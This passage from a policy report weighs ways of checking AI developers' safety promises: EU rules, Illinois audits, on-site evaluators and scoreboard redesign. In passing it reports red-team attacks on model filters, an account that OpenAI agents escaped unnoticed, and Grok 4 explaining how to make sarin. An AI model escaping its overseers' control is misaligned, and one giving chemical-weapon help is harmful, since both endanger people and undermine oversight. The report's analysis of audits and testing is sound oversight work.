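The EU has the best protection against vagueness. The Article 55 duty to assess and reduce risks applies regardless of what a company's framework promises, and a signatory's risk tiers must be measurable. The company still chooses where to set the tiers, so much depends on whether the AI Office is willing to object when a threshold is too high. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that California's government recommended safety and security standards in November, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

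### What an auditor can check

An audit can mean very different amounts of checking. Suppose a company's framework promises a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons.

The easiest check is whether the document exists and mentions the filter. Anyone with an internet connection can do this, and many scoreboard indicators rely only on this check.

An auditor can also check whether the company followed its procedure by reading internal records and interviewing staff. For example, the auditor might check whether staff tested the filter before release and whether the right official approved the results. This requires access but little expertise in biology. A company could pass this check with a filter that does not work, as long as its staff tested it as the framework describes.

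To check whether the filter works, experts have to attack it, as FAR.AI's staff did with four models' safeguards. A filter can pass such a test and still miss dangerous requests. One that misses 1% of them would block 300 randomly chosen ones in a row about 5% of the time, and real attackers look for weak points instead of choosing at random. The result also no longer applies once the company changes the model or the filter.

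In the policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic committed to commission an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it had kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The review would not cover substantive outcomes. This was still more than most companies offered, and seven of the 12 scored zero for involving even internal auditors.

Illinois will require a similar check. Under the Senate's version of SB 315, the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the audits will confirm compliance with companies' own standards. The auditor does not have to judge whether those standards are high enough or whether the safeguards work. The chemical industry's experience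 is discouraging, since certifying its members' management systems had no detectable effect on emissions or accidents.

The Illinois audit has some advantages over those certificates. The auditor must have technical experts in AI safety and see unredacted documents, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor but cannot make payment depend on the result. The developer must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days, so a scoreboard's publisher could use the findings. But the developer chooses its auditor, and an auditor that wants to be hired again the next year has a reason to be lenient.

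Few such audits seem to have happened by 2026. In July, the Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic for committing to third-party audits, before there were any results to judge. It also noted that some leading companies' frameworks still lacked genuinely independent audits. OpenAI says it has published independent reports on the Hugging Face attack, but these followed an accident, and regular audits should find problems before they cause one.

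The AI Office's power to obtain access to a model and evaluate it is the strongest legal basis for testing whether safeguards work. The Office could use this power to check a company's claims directly, although 36 people cannot do this for every important model.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A yearly audit can miss a lot at a company that changes its models every few weeks. Kaplan has therefore suggested that outside auditors work inside the companies, and one of the draft bills in Congress would place government evaluators there. Either group could watch how a company uses a model before release, which scoreboard publishers almost never see, and notice when a test gets less time than the company promised in its framework.

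Evaluators working on site would also need their own access to logs, the technical skill to interpret them and the right to contact a regulator without asking the company first. If Bonta's account is right, OpenAI's staff missed signs that its agents had escaped, so an evaluator who relied on staff reports would have missed them too.

Evaluators would also need protection from becoming too friendly with the developers they watch. American bank regulators have long kept examiners inside large banks. In 2014 ProPublica reported on secret recordings made by Carmen Segarra, a former examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The recordings suggested that her colleagues were reluctant to confront Goldman Sachs. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, but each newcomer would take time to learn how a company works, and developers would worry that evaluators might carry secrets to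 a competitor.

### Repairing the scoreboard

Publishers could improve their scoreboards without waiting for new laws, for example by giving more weight to outcomes such as how often a company loses control of its models. But careful companies find more incidents, which can make them look less safe. A developer that has 100 incidents and detects 80% of them reports 80, while a careless developer that has 200 and detects 10% reports 20 and looks four times safer. A publisher could instead score the share of known incidents that the company discovered before any outsider did. OpenAI would lose credit for the attack on Hugging Face and gain it for incidents it had found itself. This measure would still depend on companies disclosing incidents that nobody else knows about.

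Unannounced checks would be harder to manipulate. Anyone with an ordinary account can test a released model without warning, which is how AI Lab Watch found that Grok 4 would still explain how to make sarin. If publishers tested every model several times a year, a company could not prepare for one known date. But repeated testing is expensive, and two companies tested on different days might face different versions of the same attack. Such tests also cannot reveal much about a company's internal work, which outsiders would need permission to see.

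A publisher could also change some of its indicators without notice, so that companies could not write their documents around them. This would make editions harder to compare, as happened when the Transparency Index replaced most of its indicators. The Future of Life Institute avoided this problem by keeping its indicators largely the same. As a compromise, a publisher could keep a fixed core, add a dozen indicators drawn at random from a larger pool, and score the two groups separately. The random group's score would be noisy, since a company that satisfied half of a pool of 60 could easily score 33% or 67% on a random 12. Companies could also fairly complain about losing points for not disclosing something the publisher had never asked for.

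Change logs would be cheaper. Stelling and colleagues argue that without them, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a weakened promise. A scoreboard's publisher could keep a log for every company, quoting the old and new wording of each commitment, and record changes to its own method in the same place. When it changed an indicator, it could also score the previous year's evidence under the new rule, so readers could see how much of a change in score came from the company rather than the rule. This would add work to each edition, and important edits could be hard to find among many minor ones.

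The most useful change would probably be to publish separate scores for promises and verified conduct. A company that promises to protect whistleblowers would get credit in the first column, but the second would stay blank until a court record, an auditor or an independent test provided evidence. Readers could then see whether a low score meant bad conduct or missing evidence, which a single grade doesn't show. However, most of the second column would be empty at first, and journalists would find it harder to write a headline about two incomplete scores. Developers not covered by the Illinois law would also have fewer chances to fill the blanks, however well they behaved.
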